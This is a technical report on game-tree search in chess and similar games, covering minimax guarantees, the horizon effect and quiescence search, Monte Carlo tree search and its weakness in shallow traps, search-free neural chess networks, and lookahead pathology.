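Step 1 also fails when the player knows the rules but not the position, as in card games or Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players don't see each other's pieces. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case, because the only hidden fact is the other player's simultaneous choice. A player who always chooses rock will lose to an opponent who knows this, so here the opponent's knowledge lowers the player's result. Demski and Garrabrant give the standard remedy, which is to play each move with probability 1/3. The average result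 is then a tie whatever the opponent does. This restores the guarantee, but only for the average result and only if the opponent cannot predict the random choice.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026) uses chess as an example because chess players fail to foresee consequences only for lack of computation. In a comment, Jim Buhler asked what would change if the player did not know where the opponent's pieces were. West answered that his formula, which bounds the probability that further thought will reverse a decision, would still apply. It would, but it covers only what further thought could change. A player could think until more thought would no longer change the estimate and still not know where the opponent's bishop was.

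A game that is not zero-sum affects the argument differently. Suppose Max's four payoffs in the two-ply game are unchanged, but Min has separate interests and most prefers the ending in which Max receives 9. Minimax still plays Left and guarantees 4, so all four steps remain true. But if Max played Right, a competent opponent would now choose the 9. Knowing the opponent's intentions can therefore more than double Max's result, whereas in a zero-sum game Max has no reason to hope for more than the guarantee from a competent opponent. That knowledge cannot lower the guarantee.

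The remaining case concerns step 2. If a chess program's opponent could cut the power or alter the program's memory, a complete tree would have to include the states of the computer running the program, even those it passes through while computing the tree. The program would then be in the same situation as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy. More memory would not help, because the program would have to model that memory too.

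More computation can even make such an agent's decision worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's *five-and-ten problem*, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. The agent knows its own program and can reason about what it will do. If it finds a proof that the five pays more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five.

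The agent takes the five because it can prove a statement that sounds false: "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If the agent proved this statement, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore show that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, whenever the agent can show this about a statement, it can also prove the statement, so it eventually finds the proof.

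Minimax avoids this trap in chess. It determines where a rejected move would have led by examining the positions that could follow it, and those positions contain no information about which move the program will choose.

### Five difficulties and where they disappear

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* writes minimax for a game of *n* rounds as a single formula. In round *k*, the player chooses the move *y*ₖ that achieves the first maximum in

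max over *y*ₖ, min over *o*ₖ, …, max over *y*ₙ, min over *o*ₙ of *V*(*y*₁*o*₁…*y*ₙ*o*ₙ).

Each *y* is one of the player's moves, each *o* is one of the opponent's, and *V* is the payoff of the finished game. Hutter adds dummy moves to shorter games so that they all last *n* rounds. A bounded player cannot carry out this calculation for chess, so it faces at least five difficulties. Each one is removed by a particular part of the formula.

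**Judging unfinished positions.** *V* applies only to finished games, so its values come from the rules and the player never has to estimate them. Shannon noted that an exact evaluation of a chess position has only three possible values, while an approximate one has a more or less continuous range. Two winning positions are equally good for a player who never makes mistakes. But Shannon thought the continuous range was right for practical play, because a win may be easy for a player who is a queen ahead and very difficult for one who is only a pawn ahead.

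**Reading meaning into an opponent's move.** When a strong opponent leaves a queen where Max can capture it, a human player wonders why, and Ngo's proposal for valuing positions starts from this kind of suspicion. In the formula, the minimum over *o*ₖ ranges over every legal reply, so the search has already valued the position with the queen left there before the opponent moves. If capturing the queen is a mistake, the capture already has a low value. Max learns from the opponent's move which position in the tree has arisen, but nothing new about the positions' values. Ngo himself observed that knowing the entire tree should make the opponent's intentions irrelevant to this question.

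**Fearing a deeper opponent.** Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that a weaker player cannot exactly predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Minimax doesn't need this prediction, because the minimum in its formula covers every reply, including Deep Blue's. The opponent also cannot look further ahead than the unbounded player, who has already followed every line to the end of the game.

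**Predicting one's own later choices.** A program with a limited search may give up a knight because it has found a way to win the piece back. Two moves later it searches a little further, finds a flaw in the plan and abandons it, now a knight down. Its first calculation relied on a later choice that it did not make. The minimax formula also relies on later choices, since it takes a maximum at each of the player's remaining turns. But an unbounded player will compute the same values for the same positions on those turns, so it will choose a move at least as good as the earlier calculation assumed. Demski and Garrabrant treat trust in one's future self as an unsolved problem for agents that learn and grow, but an unbounded minimax player has nothing to learn about the game between moves.

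Unlimited computation removes the difficulty of deciding when to stop thinking. The game tree is finite, so the calculation stops once it has evaluated every line or proved that the remaining lines cannot affect the answer. A bounded player has to stop earlier, when more search might still reverse the decision. West describes how Stockfish, the leading chess engine, searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. The player needs unlimited time as well as a finite tree, because when a clock is running, even a calculation that is certain to finish may take too long to be worth starting.

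### Knowing the rules without knowing who wins

Kurt Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two computer agents about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second says yes. The first replies that the second must then also know whether White can force a win. The second agrees after reflecting, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

Shannon had imagined two players with unlimited intellects, Mr. A and Mr. B, for whom this would be the right conclusion. They draw for colours and look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw. Konolige's agents behave like these players, although no computer then or since could search the tree and give them the result.

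The agents assume logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them. Konolige calls this assumption *consequential closure*, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Much of the agents' reasoning is correct. Chess is finite, so the answer does follow from the rules in a finite number of steps. Konolige's full paper, reprinted as an appendix in Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), adds that each step is almost trivial, since it only requires checking which moves are legal and where they lead. The agents' mistake is to treat an answer that somebody could derive in principle as one that they already have.

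Konolige wrote the dialogue to criticise the formal models of belief that AI researchers then used. In these models, as Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Then it leads to a draw in every world where the rules of chess hold, and an agent who knows the rules considers no other worlds possible. The model therefore implies that the agent knows the result, so it cannot describe actual chess players, who know the rules but not the result of perfect play.

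Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of repairing the standard model. In one of them, *algorithmic knowledge*, an agent knows a fact only if the agent's procedure returns "Yes" for it. An ordinary chess program would then know that a position contains a checkmate in two moves, but not whether White can force a win from the start. Konolige's repair gives the agent a stock of beliefs and rules for deriving new ones, which may yield only some of the logical consequences. He shows that if the derivations become logically complete, his model becomes the standard one, so the logically omniscient agent is a limiting case of the bounded agent.

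More computing power does not always bring an agent closer to that limit. Konolige calls the chess players' condition *resource-limited incompleteness* and distinguishes it from *fundamental logical incompleteness*, in which the agent lacks a rule of inference. His example is a pupil who has to solve *x* + *a* = *b* for *x* but does not know that one may subtract the same quantity from both sides. Extra time will not help a pupil who applies only the rules they already have. Minimax needs only the rules of the game and the ability to compare numbers, so a chess player with unlimited time would not be missing any rule of inference.

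Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) raises a similar puzzle about numbers. The largest known prime at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The first prime above it is also a definite number, and one could write a program guaranteed to find it within a number of steps stated in advance, yet nobody would call it a known prime. According to Aaronson, this is because there is an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no known method provably finds the second as efficiently.

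The result of perfect play in chess is like the second number, because a known program would certainly find it. The comparison is inexact because "efficient" here describes how the step count grows as the numbers get longer, and ordinary chess, unlike the generalised game, has a fixed size. For ordinary chess, it is simpler to say that nobody has carried out the calculation.

A bounded reasoner can sometimes learn a distant consequence without searching for it. Shannon considered a version of chess in which players may pass instead of moving, and proved that White can at least draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces a mirror image of the position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either. The proof takes a few lines and examines no part of the game tree. Players cannot pass in ordinary chess, so the proof does not establish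 the same result there.

### A guarantee is not the highest expected score

Mr. A and Mr. B have no reason to play on because both play perfectly. If Mr. B were an ordinary club player, Mr. A would do better to decline the draw and wait for a mistake. More generally, Hutter states in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that minimax is optimal only if both players behave rationally. A player who learns from past moves that the opponent has weaknesses may do better by deviating from minimax.

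In the two-ply game, suppose that Min chooses the wrong reply with probability *e*, whichever move Max has made. Left is then worth 4 + 3*e* on average and Right is worth 3 + 6*e*, so Right is better if *e* is more than 1/3. Minimax plays Left whatever the value of *e*. At *e* = 0.4, the averages are 5.2 for Left and 5.4 for Right. Choosing Right at this error rate gains 0.2 on average, but Max receives only 3 whenever Min replies correctly, which is 1 less than Left guarantees.

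This does not contradict the four-step argument, which concerns only what can lower the guarantee. No amount of searching will reveal *e*, because *e* is a fact about the opponent and the tree contains only the rules and their consequences. To use *e*, the player needs an *opponent model*, a description of how a particular opponent chooses moves, including mistaken ones.

Two of the five habits on Ngo's list therefore remain useful to a player with unlimited computation: choosing sharp positions when behind, and exploiting the opponent's style. Minimax does neither. It ranks all moves in a lost position equally, so it may choose one that lets even a beginner find the win over one that would give a grandmaster trouble. The other three habits help a player who might have overlooked something or who is judging how dangerous the opponent is. An unbounded player overlooks nothing, and needs to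 know the opponent's strength only when trying to do better than the result minimax guarantees.

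## Stopping the search early

The oldest way for a program to play a game as large as chess is to stop the search after a fixed number of plies and treat the estimated values of the positions reached as if they were actual results of the game.

### An exact answer for a different game

*Depth-limited minimax* takes a depth *d* and an evaluation function *e*. It computes a value *v*(*p*, *d*) for a position *p* by the same rules as the minimax value *v*(*p*), except that *d* falls by 1 with each ply. When *d* reaches 0 at a position that is not final, the value of that position is its estimate under *e*.

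Matthew Lai's *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine of the same name, gives this procedure as a short program. Its example of a very simple evaluation function adds up both sides' pieces, each weighted by a constant. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a queen 9.

The proof of minimax's guarantee started its induction from the final positions, but here the induction starts mostly from estimates. Every later step still works, so Max has a strategy that guarantees *v*(*p*, *d*), but only in a game that stops after *d* plies and is scored by *e*. In the two-ply game (4 or 7 after Left, 3 or 9 after Right), suppose that the evaluation function estimates each position by the average of its replies. A one-ply search then values Left at 5.5 and Right at 6, so it plays Right. That is the correct move in the one-ply game, but in the real game it lowers Max's guarantee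 from 4 to 3.

The substitute game also changes from turn to turn. After each side has moved, the program searches *d* plies from the new position, so the positions it estimates are two plies deeper in the game than before. The value it computed earlier depended on following a strategy for the old substitute game, and the new search may lead it to abandon that strategy partway through.

A good enough evaluation function would restore an approximate guarantee. If *e* never differs from the true value by more than ε, neither does *v*(*p*, *d*), because taking the largest or smallest of several numbers cannot increase the largest error among them. The chosen move is then at most 2ε worse than the best one. But in chess the true values are only +1, 0 and −1. An evaluation function that rates even one lost position as level has an ε of at least 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a move that turns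 a win into a loss. The bound also doesn't improve with depth. Deeper search usually helps chess programs, but in some games it makes decisions worse, an effect called lookahead pathology.

### Losses just past the last ply

Suppose a program searches three plies and one of its bishops is trapped. If it makes a quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop on the second ply, and the search returns −3. The program could instead push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen. The opponent's best reply is to take the pawn, the program makes another move, and the search stops. The bishop is still on the board, so the search returns −1, and the program chooses the pawn push. On the fourth ply the opponent takes the bishop anyway, and the program is down 4 instead of 3.

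Hans Berliner named this error the *horizon effect* in 1973. The error can repeat: after losing the pawn, the program searches again, finds that it is about to lose the bishop, and may give up another pawn if that delays the loss by two more plies. A five-ply search would have avoided the first mistake, but it would make the same mistake if two pawn sacrifices in a row pushed the loss past the fifth ply. Lai points out in *Giraffe* that searching deeper cannot solve the problem, because there is a horizon at every depth.

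Stopping the search early can also make a bad move look profitable. If a queen captures a defended pawn on the last ply, a count of the pieces gives +1, although the opponent will take the queen on the next ply and leave the program at −8. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) uses a capture on the last ply to introduce *quiescence search*, which continues past the depth limit until the position is quiet. Shannon had already warned in his 1950 paper that a simple evaluation function works only in relatively quiescent positions.

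Quiescence search corrects the mistake with the bishop. After the pawn sacrifice, the opponent can capture something, so the search continues for another ply and finds −4. The program then chooses the quiet move, which scores −3. To save time, programs usually restrict this extra search to captures and a few other forcing moves. Lai notes that they usually set no depth limit for it and rely on the lines ending by themselves. Lines made only of captures must end, because each capture removes a piece.

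Because of this restriction, quiescence search can miss a threat that begins with a quiet move. Suppose the bishop is trapped but nothing attacks it yet, so the opponent needs one quiet move to attack it and another to take it. After the pawn sacrifice, the three-ply search ends in a position with no captures. Quiescence search treats the position as quiet and returns −1, and the program gives up the pawn as before. Including more kinds of moves would detect the threat, but it would also bring back the large tree that the depth limit was meant to avoid.

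*Singular extensions* add depth in a different place, after a move that is more promising than all the others in its position. *Research Re* (2024), a study of game-tree search, describes how a program uses shallow searches to look for such a move and then searches it more deeply. In the first version of the example, taking the pawn is the opponent's only good reply, so the program extends that line by a ply and finds the loss of the bishop. If the opponent has two good replies, neither is singular and the program adds no depth. The shallow searches have horizons too, so they may also pick the wrong move. If the total time is fixed, extending one line leaves less time for the others.

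These remedies work well in practice. According to *Research Re*, carefully chosen quiescence rules helped Richard Greenblatt's program become the best of its time. By 1973, computers were fast enough for Chess 4.0 to win by searching every move to a fixed depth, but it still used quiescence search at the end of each line.

### Sampling instead of searching every line

Go has a much larger branching factor than chess, and for a long time nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. *Monte Carlo tree search* deals with both problems by sampling lines of play and giving more samples to the moves that look better. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) lists the four steps that a program repeats until its time runs out:

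1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds one new position.
3. *Simulation.* It estimates that position, traditionally by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. *Backpropagation.* It uses the result to update the visit count and average result of every move on the path.

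The best-known version, *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), selects the move *a* in position *s* with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result so far of move *a* in position *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has chosen *a* there. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have been tried few times. On the opponent's turns, the program uses the same rule from the opponent's side.

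Suppose results range from 0 to 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.6 from 80 samples, and move B has an average of 0.5 from 20. With the usual constant, *C* = √2, A scores 0.94 and B scores 1.18, so the program samples B next. With *C* = 0.4, A scores 0.696 and B scores 0.692, so it samples A instead.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, contrasts Monte Carlo tree search with minimax, which puts equal effort into every part of the tree, however unpromising. It also notes that Monte Carlo tree search backs up averages, whereas minimax backs up the largest and smallest values. If 29 of the opponent's 30 replies lead to a draw and one wins, minimax scores the position −1 (a loss). An average over equal samples of all 30 is about −0.03, and it approaches −1 only once the program has sampled the winning reply far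 more often than the rest.

### Short forced losses

This difference matters most when a single careless move loses quickly. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a *level-k trap* if moving into it gives the opponent a forced win within *k* plies. A minimax search of *k* + 1 plies always detects such a trap before the player moves into it.

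One study measured how often chess positions allow a player to move into a trap. It examined positions from 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, roughly 12% of the positions contained a legal move into a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers considered such sudden losses highly unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board.

In the next test, UCT could examine as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. The table shows the values UCT gave its preferred move and the move into the trap, for one chess position at each level. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

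| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT barely distinguished a forced loss from its best move, and more samples helped surprisingly little. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap, so that every sample passed through it, and gave it ten times as many positions as minimax needed. Its estimate fell to −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at level 5, and at level 7 only some runs found the forced win. UCT searched too far down the tree, with almost 95% of its samples in the level-7 trap going deeper than seven plies.

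Four positions are a small sample, but the same researchers found a similar weakness over whole games. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012), they first removed all chess knowledge from both methods, so that minimax had to estimate unfinished positions from a single random game. UCT scored 74% against a two-ply minimax search and 96% against a six-ply one, with similar amounts of computation. When they gave both methods GNU Chess's evaluation function, UCT with 50,000 samples per move was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search. Sampling therefore made up for a missing evaluation function, but used a good one much less effectively than minimax did.

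Neural networks have since replaced random play in the simulation step. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, use a network both to evaluate positions and to suggest which moves to sample first. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives computer-chess Elo ratings from April 2026 of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search. A 200-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 76%. The gap can't be attributed to the search method alone, because the two programs also evaluate positions differently, but Leela's rating shows that sampling is no longer hopeless in chess. In Go, sampling led to superhuman programs, although people later found ways to beat some of them.

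### Guarantees in the limit

UCT's estimates converge to the true minimax values as the number of samples grows without limit. The logarithm in its formula keeps growing while a move goes unchosen, so UCT eventually tries every move again, however bad it looked at first. As the samples accumulate, they concentrate on the best moves for each side. This result gives little information about how good the estimates are after a million samples.

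In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a case in which UCT converges extremely slowly. Only one player moves, and each of *D* steps offers two choices. Leaving the best path at the first step gives a reward of (*D* − 1)/*D*, leaving it at the second gives (*D* − 2)/*D*, and so on. Only staying on the path to the end gives 1. With 20 steps, the reward for leaving falls by 0.05 at each step, from 0.95 to 0, so the path looks worse the further UCT follows it.

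Until UCT finds the payoff of 1, it prefers to leave the path early, and returns only when the second term of its formula has grown enough. Coquelin and Munos show that *n* visits to a position on the path require at least exp(*n*/(2*D*²)) visits to the position before it. This has little force while *n* is small. But with 20 steps, a position that needs 20,000 visits requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ visits to the one before it, which in turn requires a number of visits with about 39 million digits one step further back. Exhaustive search would examine 2²⁰ endings, about a million. (The paper also gives a figure of 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ samples for a variant of UCT that explores more, but the calculation fails to square one of its factors at each step, so the figure is unreliable.)

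Real games are rarely so misleading, but averaging slows UCT in milder cases too. According to a formula in Ramanujan and colleagues' second paper, a winning move that averages 0 after 1,000 samples needs another 2,333 to reach an average of 0.7, even if every one is a win. In one experiment on artificial trees, UCT needed an average of 560 samples to settle on a winning strategy when its first few samples favoured the right move, and 3,800 when they favoured the wrong one.

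Some procedures, including the basic form of *Unbounded Best-First Minimax*, never reach the right answer, however long they run. "Unbounded" here means that the procedure has no fixed depth limit, but it must still act within a limited time, so it is bounded in the sense used in this report. At each step it extends the line of play that currently looks best, then recomputes the minimax values of the tree built so far.

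Suppose one move ends the game in a draw, worth 0, and another leads to an unfinished position with an estimated value of −0.1. The procedure selects the draw and tries to extend that line, but the game is already over. The values stay the same, so it selects the draw again at each step and never examines the other move, which may win.

*Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) analyses a remedy called *completion*. The program marks a position as resolved once its value is certain, and spends further search only on unresolved positions. A final position is resolved from the start. Any other position becomes resolved when one of its moves leads to a resolved win for the player to move, or when all of its moves lead to resolved positions. Each step of the search either adds a new position or resolves an old one. A finite game has finitely many positions,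 so the search eventually resolves the starting position and finds the best strategy.

Cohen-Solal measured the benefit of completion at a realistic time limit by playing the version with it against the version without it in 22 games, with ten seconds per move and about 2,700 matches per game. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the version with completion scored 6.34% on average. It gained 28% in ordinary Othello and 24% on a larger Othello board, but only 1% in chess, with a margin of error of 1%, and nothing in Hex. A likely reason is that ten seconds of search reaches proven results more often in Othello, where the board fills up and the game has to end.

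### Chess without search

A program can also rely almost entirely on its evaluation function and search one ply or none. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how far this can go in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter neural network to predict Stockfish's estimates, then had it play the legal move it rated highest.

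The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also measured the effect of search more directly in a tournament, whose ratings are on a separate scale.

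| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2711 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column shows results using only the network that evaluates positions, and the last column shows results with 400 samples of Monte Carlo tree search per move. Search added more than 400 points to each. The new network scored 412 points below the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

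Like minimax, their network had trouble choosing between moves of equal value. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To fix this, they used Stockfish when the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, so the resulting player still relied on search to finish some of its wins.

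Later networks are stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a network designed for playing strength rather than for imitating Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms theirs at a similar size with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), by Lin, Jin and colleagues, tested a later Leela network without search on puzzles that have a forced checkmate. The network solved 99.6% of the mates in one, 89.0% of the mates in three and 70.7% of the mates in five, whereas a nine-ply minimax search would solve all of these puzzles.

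Even the 0.4% failure rate at one move is striking, because a one-ply search cannot miss an immediate checkmate. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which the network gave the checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By altering parts of the network's internal calculation, they traced the error to excessive weight on defensive considerations around one pawn. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies 8,648 puzzles for which an earlier layer of a Leela network produced the solution but the final layer did not. In 77.5% of them, the second-to-last layer's output was closer than the final layer's to the result of a search like the one used in training.

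Training may be part of the cause. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The moves a search samples most often are only a rough guide to the moves that work best for a player who cannot search afterwards. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions the weaker network gets into. The paper proposes that the network should learn from games it plays against itself without search. It also cautions that nobody has tested the claims of master strength for such networks in slow games.

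*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured how much search adds to one fixed network. Without search, the network had a rating of 1,658. With 100,000 samples per move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card, the rating rose to 3,251. The last tenfold increase in samples added only 137 points of that 1,593-point gain.

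## When searching deeper makes decisions worse

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, and for a long time almost everyone who worked on game-playing programs assumed this held in general. Around 1980, two researchers independently found models where it did not hold. Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of minimax and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, was surprised to find that backed-up values were slightly less trustworthy than the direct estimates they came from. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random.

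This is *lookahead pathology*. A program that plays equally badly at every depth doesn't have it. (More search can also hurt a program in chess played at odds, where one side starts with fewer pieces, but that has to do with the opponent's mistakes.)

### How errors grow on the way up

Suppose that every position is a win or a loss and offers two moves. The evaluation function misjudges each position at the last ply with probability *e*, independently of the others. Minimax then backs the values up by one ply, with these results:

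| Successors, for the player to move | Backed-up value is wrong if | Probability | With *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lost | At least one looks won | 2*e* − *e*² | 0.19 |
| Both won | Both look lost | *e*² | 0.01 |
| One won, one lost | Both look lost | *e*(1 − *e*) | 0.09 |

A position with two lost successors is lost, but it looks won if the evaluation function mistakes either successor for a win, because the search takes the maximum of the two values. A position with two won successors looks lost only if the evaluation function gets both wrong.

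For small *e*, the average error grows if positions with two lost successors are more common than positions with two won ones. If *A* and *B* are the respective shares of these positions, the average error after one ply is about (1 + *A* − *B*)*e*.

In a deep tree whose final results are independent of each other, *A* is larger. Such a tree gives both players a reasonable chance only if the player to move is winning in 61.8% of positions at every level, since any other share drifts towards 0 or 1 as the tree gets deeper. Each successor is then won for the player choosing it with probability 0.382. Both successors are lost in 38.2% of positions, both are won in 14.6%, and 47.2% have one of each. With *e* = 0.1, the average error after one ply is

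0.382 × 0.19 + 0.146 × 0.01 + 0.472 × 0.09 = 0.117.

Won and lost positions now have different error rates, so the next step must use a separate rate for each. The average error rises to 14.1% after two plies, 19.3% after four and 25.4% after six, even though the evaluation function is equally accurate at every depth.

### Pearl's board-splitting games

Judea Pearl invented a game with this structure to study the efficiency of search procedures. Each square of the board starts with a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other cuts what remains horizontally and does the same. They alternate until one square is left, and the player who made the last cut wins if that square contains a 1. The game is fair if each square has a 38.2% chance of containing a 1.

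In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) analysed minimax with the obvious evaluation function, the number of 1s left on the board. He calculated how often minimax picks the winning move in positions where one move wins and the other loses. For comparison he devised *incremental games*, which have the same moves but a different way of filling the board. Each move in the game tree receives +1 or −1 at random, and a square contains a 1 if the numbers on the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values.

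The table shows how often minimax chose correctly with 12 plies left to play. The figures for incremental games come from 3,200 simulated games in Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983).

| Search depth | Board splitting | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 95.1% |
| 7 | 59.9% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 98.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

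In board splitting, a ten-ply search does hardly better than a coin toss, but an eleven-ply search is perfect. The eleventh ply reaches positions one ply before the end of the game, where the evaluation function is exact, and this removes all the errors that had built up.

More moves per position make the problem worse. With seven plies left and two moves per position, searching five plies instead of one raised minimax's accuracy in board splitting from 76.2% to 81.1%. With five moves per position, the deeper search lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 53.8%. In incremental games with five moves per position, it raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.8%.

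Nau also proved a theorem that helps explain this. The theorem assumes that the evaluation function has at least some fixed chance of giving any position its highest possible score, and that this chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same level. If there are enough moves per position, almost every position one ply up then has a successor with the top score. As the search gets deeper, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same value, in which case the program has to choose among them at random. Board splitting is pathological even though it doesn't meet every condition of the theorem, because a lost board can never consist entirely of 1s. The conditions are therefore sufficient for pathology but not necessary.

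### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau argued against the explanation that chess avoids pathology because its evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of the game, giving deeper searches better information. In board splitting, counting 1s also becomes much more accurate near the end. With a one-ply search, it finds the winning move 58.8% of the time with 15 plies left and 94.7% with three left, yet board splitting is still pathological. The chess evaluation functions of the time were also notoriously inaccurate in endgames.

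Nau's own explanation was that nearby chess positions resemble each other. A single move usually changes little on the board, so a strong position tends to have strong successors. To see why this helps, suppose every position in part of the two-move tree is won for Max, and *e* is again 0.1. If Max moves just above the last ply, the error falls to 0.01, and backing up through Min's move then raises it to 0.02. If Min moves there, the error first rises to 0.19 and then falls to 0.036. In both cases, the error shrinks over the two plies for any *e* below 0.382, and a search can then distinguish a mostly winning part of the tree from a mostly losing one.

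Early endings also help, because a final position has an exact value. Nau reports two findings by Pearl about one class of games. The evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra ply to prevent pathology, but pathology disappears if some lines of play end early at random. (In the two-move tree above, a fall from 10% to just under 7% over two plies is enough, so the requirement depends on the game and on the measure of error.) Chess has many early endings, since a careless move can allow checkmate at almost any stage.

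Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, written in the 1980s, tested Pearl's explanation without changing the rules of board splitting. Every game still lasted the same number of plies, but a new evaluation function recognised some forced wins before the end. For example, the player who cuts horizontally can always keep a full row of 1s and so force a win. Likewise, a full column of 0s wins for the other player. A diagonal of 1s also wins for the horizontal player, who can answer every vertical cut by keeping the matching part of the diagonal. The function gave these boards the highest or lowest possible score and scored all others by counting their 1s.

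Abramson ran 100 random games at each depth. In each game, one player looked only at the next moves while the other searched deeper, and both used the same evaluation function. The new function produced no pathology in any setting where counting 1s had. It also helped where there had been no pathology. In one 12-level game, the horizontal player searching to level 10 won 66 of 100 games by counting 1s and 90 with the new function. Part of that gain may come from the diagonal rule, which only favours the horizontal player. With 100 games per setting, chance could also shift a result by up to ten percentage points, enough to hide a mild pathology.

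A companion paper, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (Abramson, 1985), proves that an evaluation function that doesn't check for certain winning patterns becomes less likely to force wins as search deepens. Together the two papers make a good case that exact values partway through the tree are what matters, whether they come from the rules or the evaluation function.

The number of values that an evaluation function can return can also affect whether deeper search makes decisions worse. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, Luštrek describes work with Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams. They replaced the wins and losses in Beal's pathological model with real numbers, and the pathology disappeared. In their version, the evaluation function adds the same amount of random noise at every depth, and the values of neighbouring positions don't have to be related.

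The reason is that a clear win is less likely than a narrow one to be scored as a loss. If positive values are wins and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the evaluation function scores a position worth 0.2 as a loss 42% of the time, but a position worth 3 only about once in 740. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so from a balanced position a shallow search reaches mostly balanced positions, while a deeper one also reaches clear wins and losses. In terms of the two-move tree, *e* falls with depth even though the noise does not.

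Luštrek also explains how taking a maximum can reduce noise. Suppose that two moves have true values of 5 and 4, so the position is worth 5. If the evaluation function underrates the better move at 3 and gets the other one right, the backed-up value is 4, which is off by 1 instead of 2. Overrating the weaker move at 7 would do harm, but an error that large is less likely. This benefit disappears when only a few values are possible. Backing up eliminates the highest and lowest values until, after a few plies, only two are left, which reproduces Beal's model and its pathology. This happens sooner when each position has more moves.

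### Searching with random evaluations

In chess, deeper search helps even if the evaluation function contains no chess knowledge. Don Beal and Martin Smith reported in 1994 that a program which gave a random number to each position at the end of its search played better the deeper it searched.

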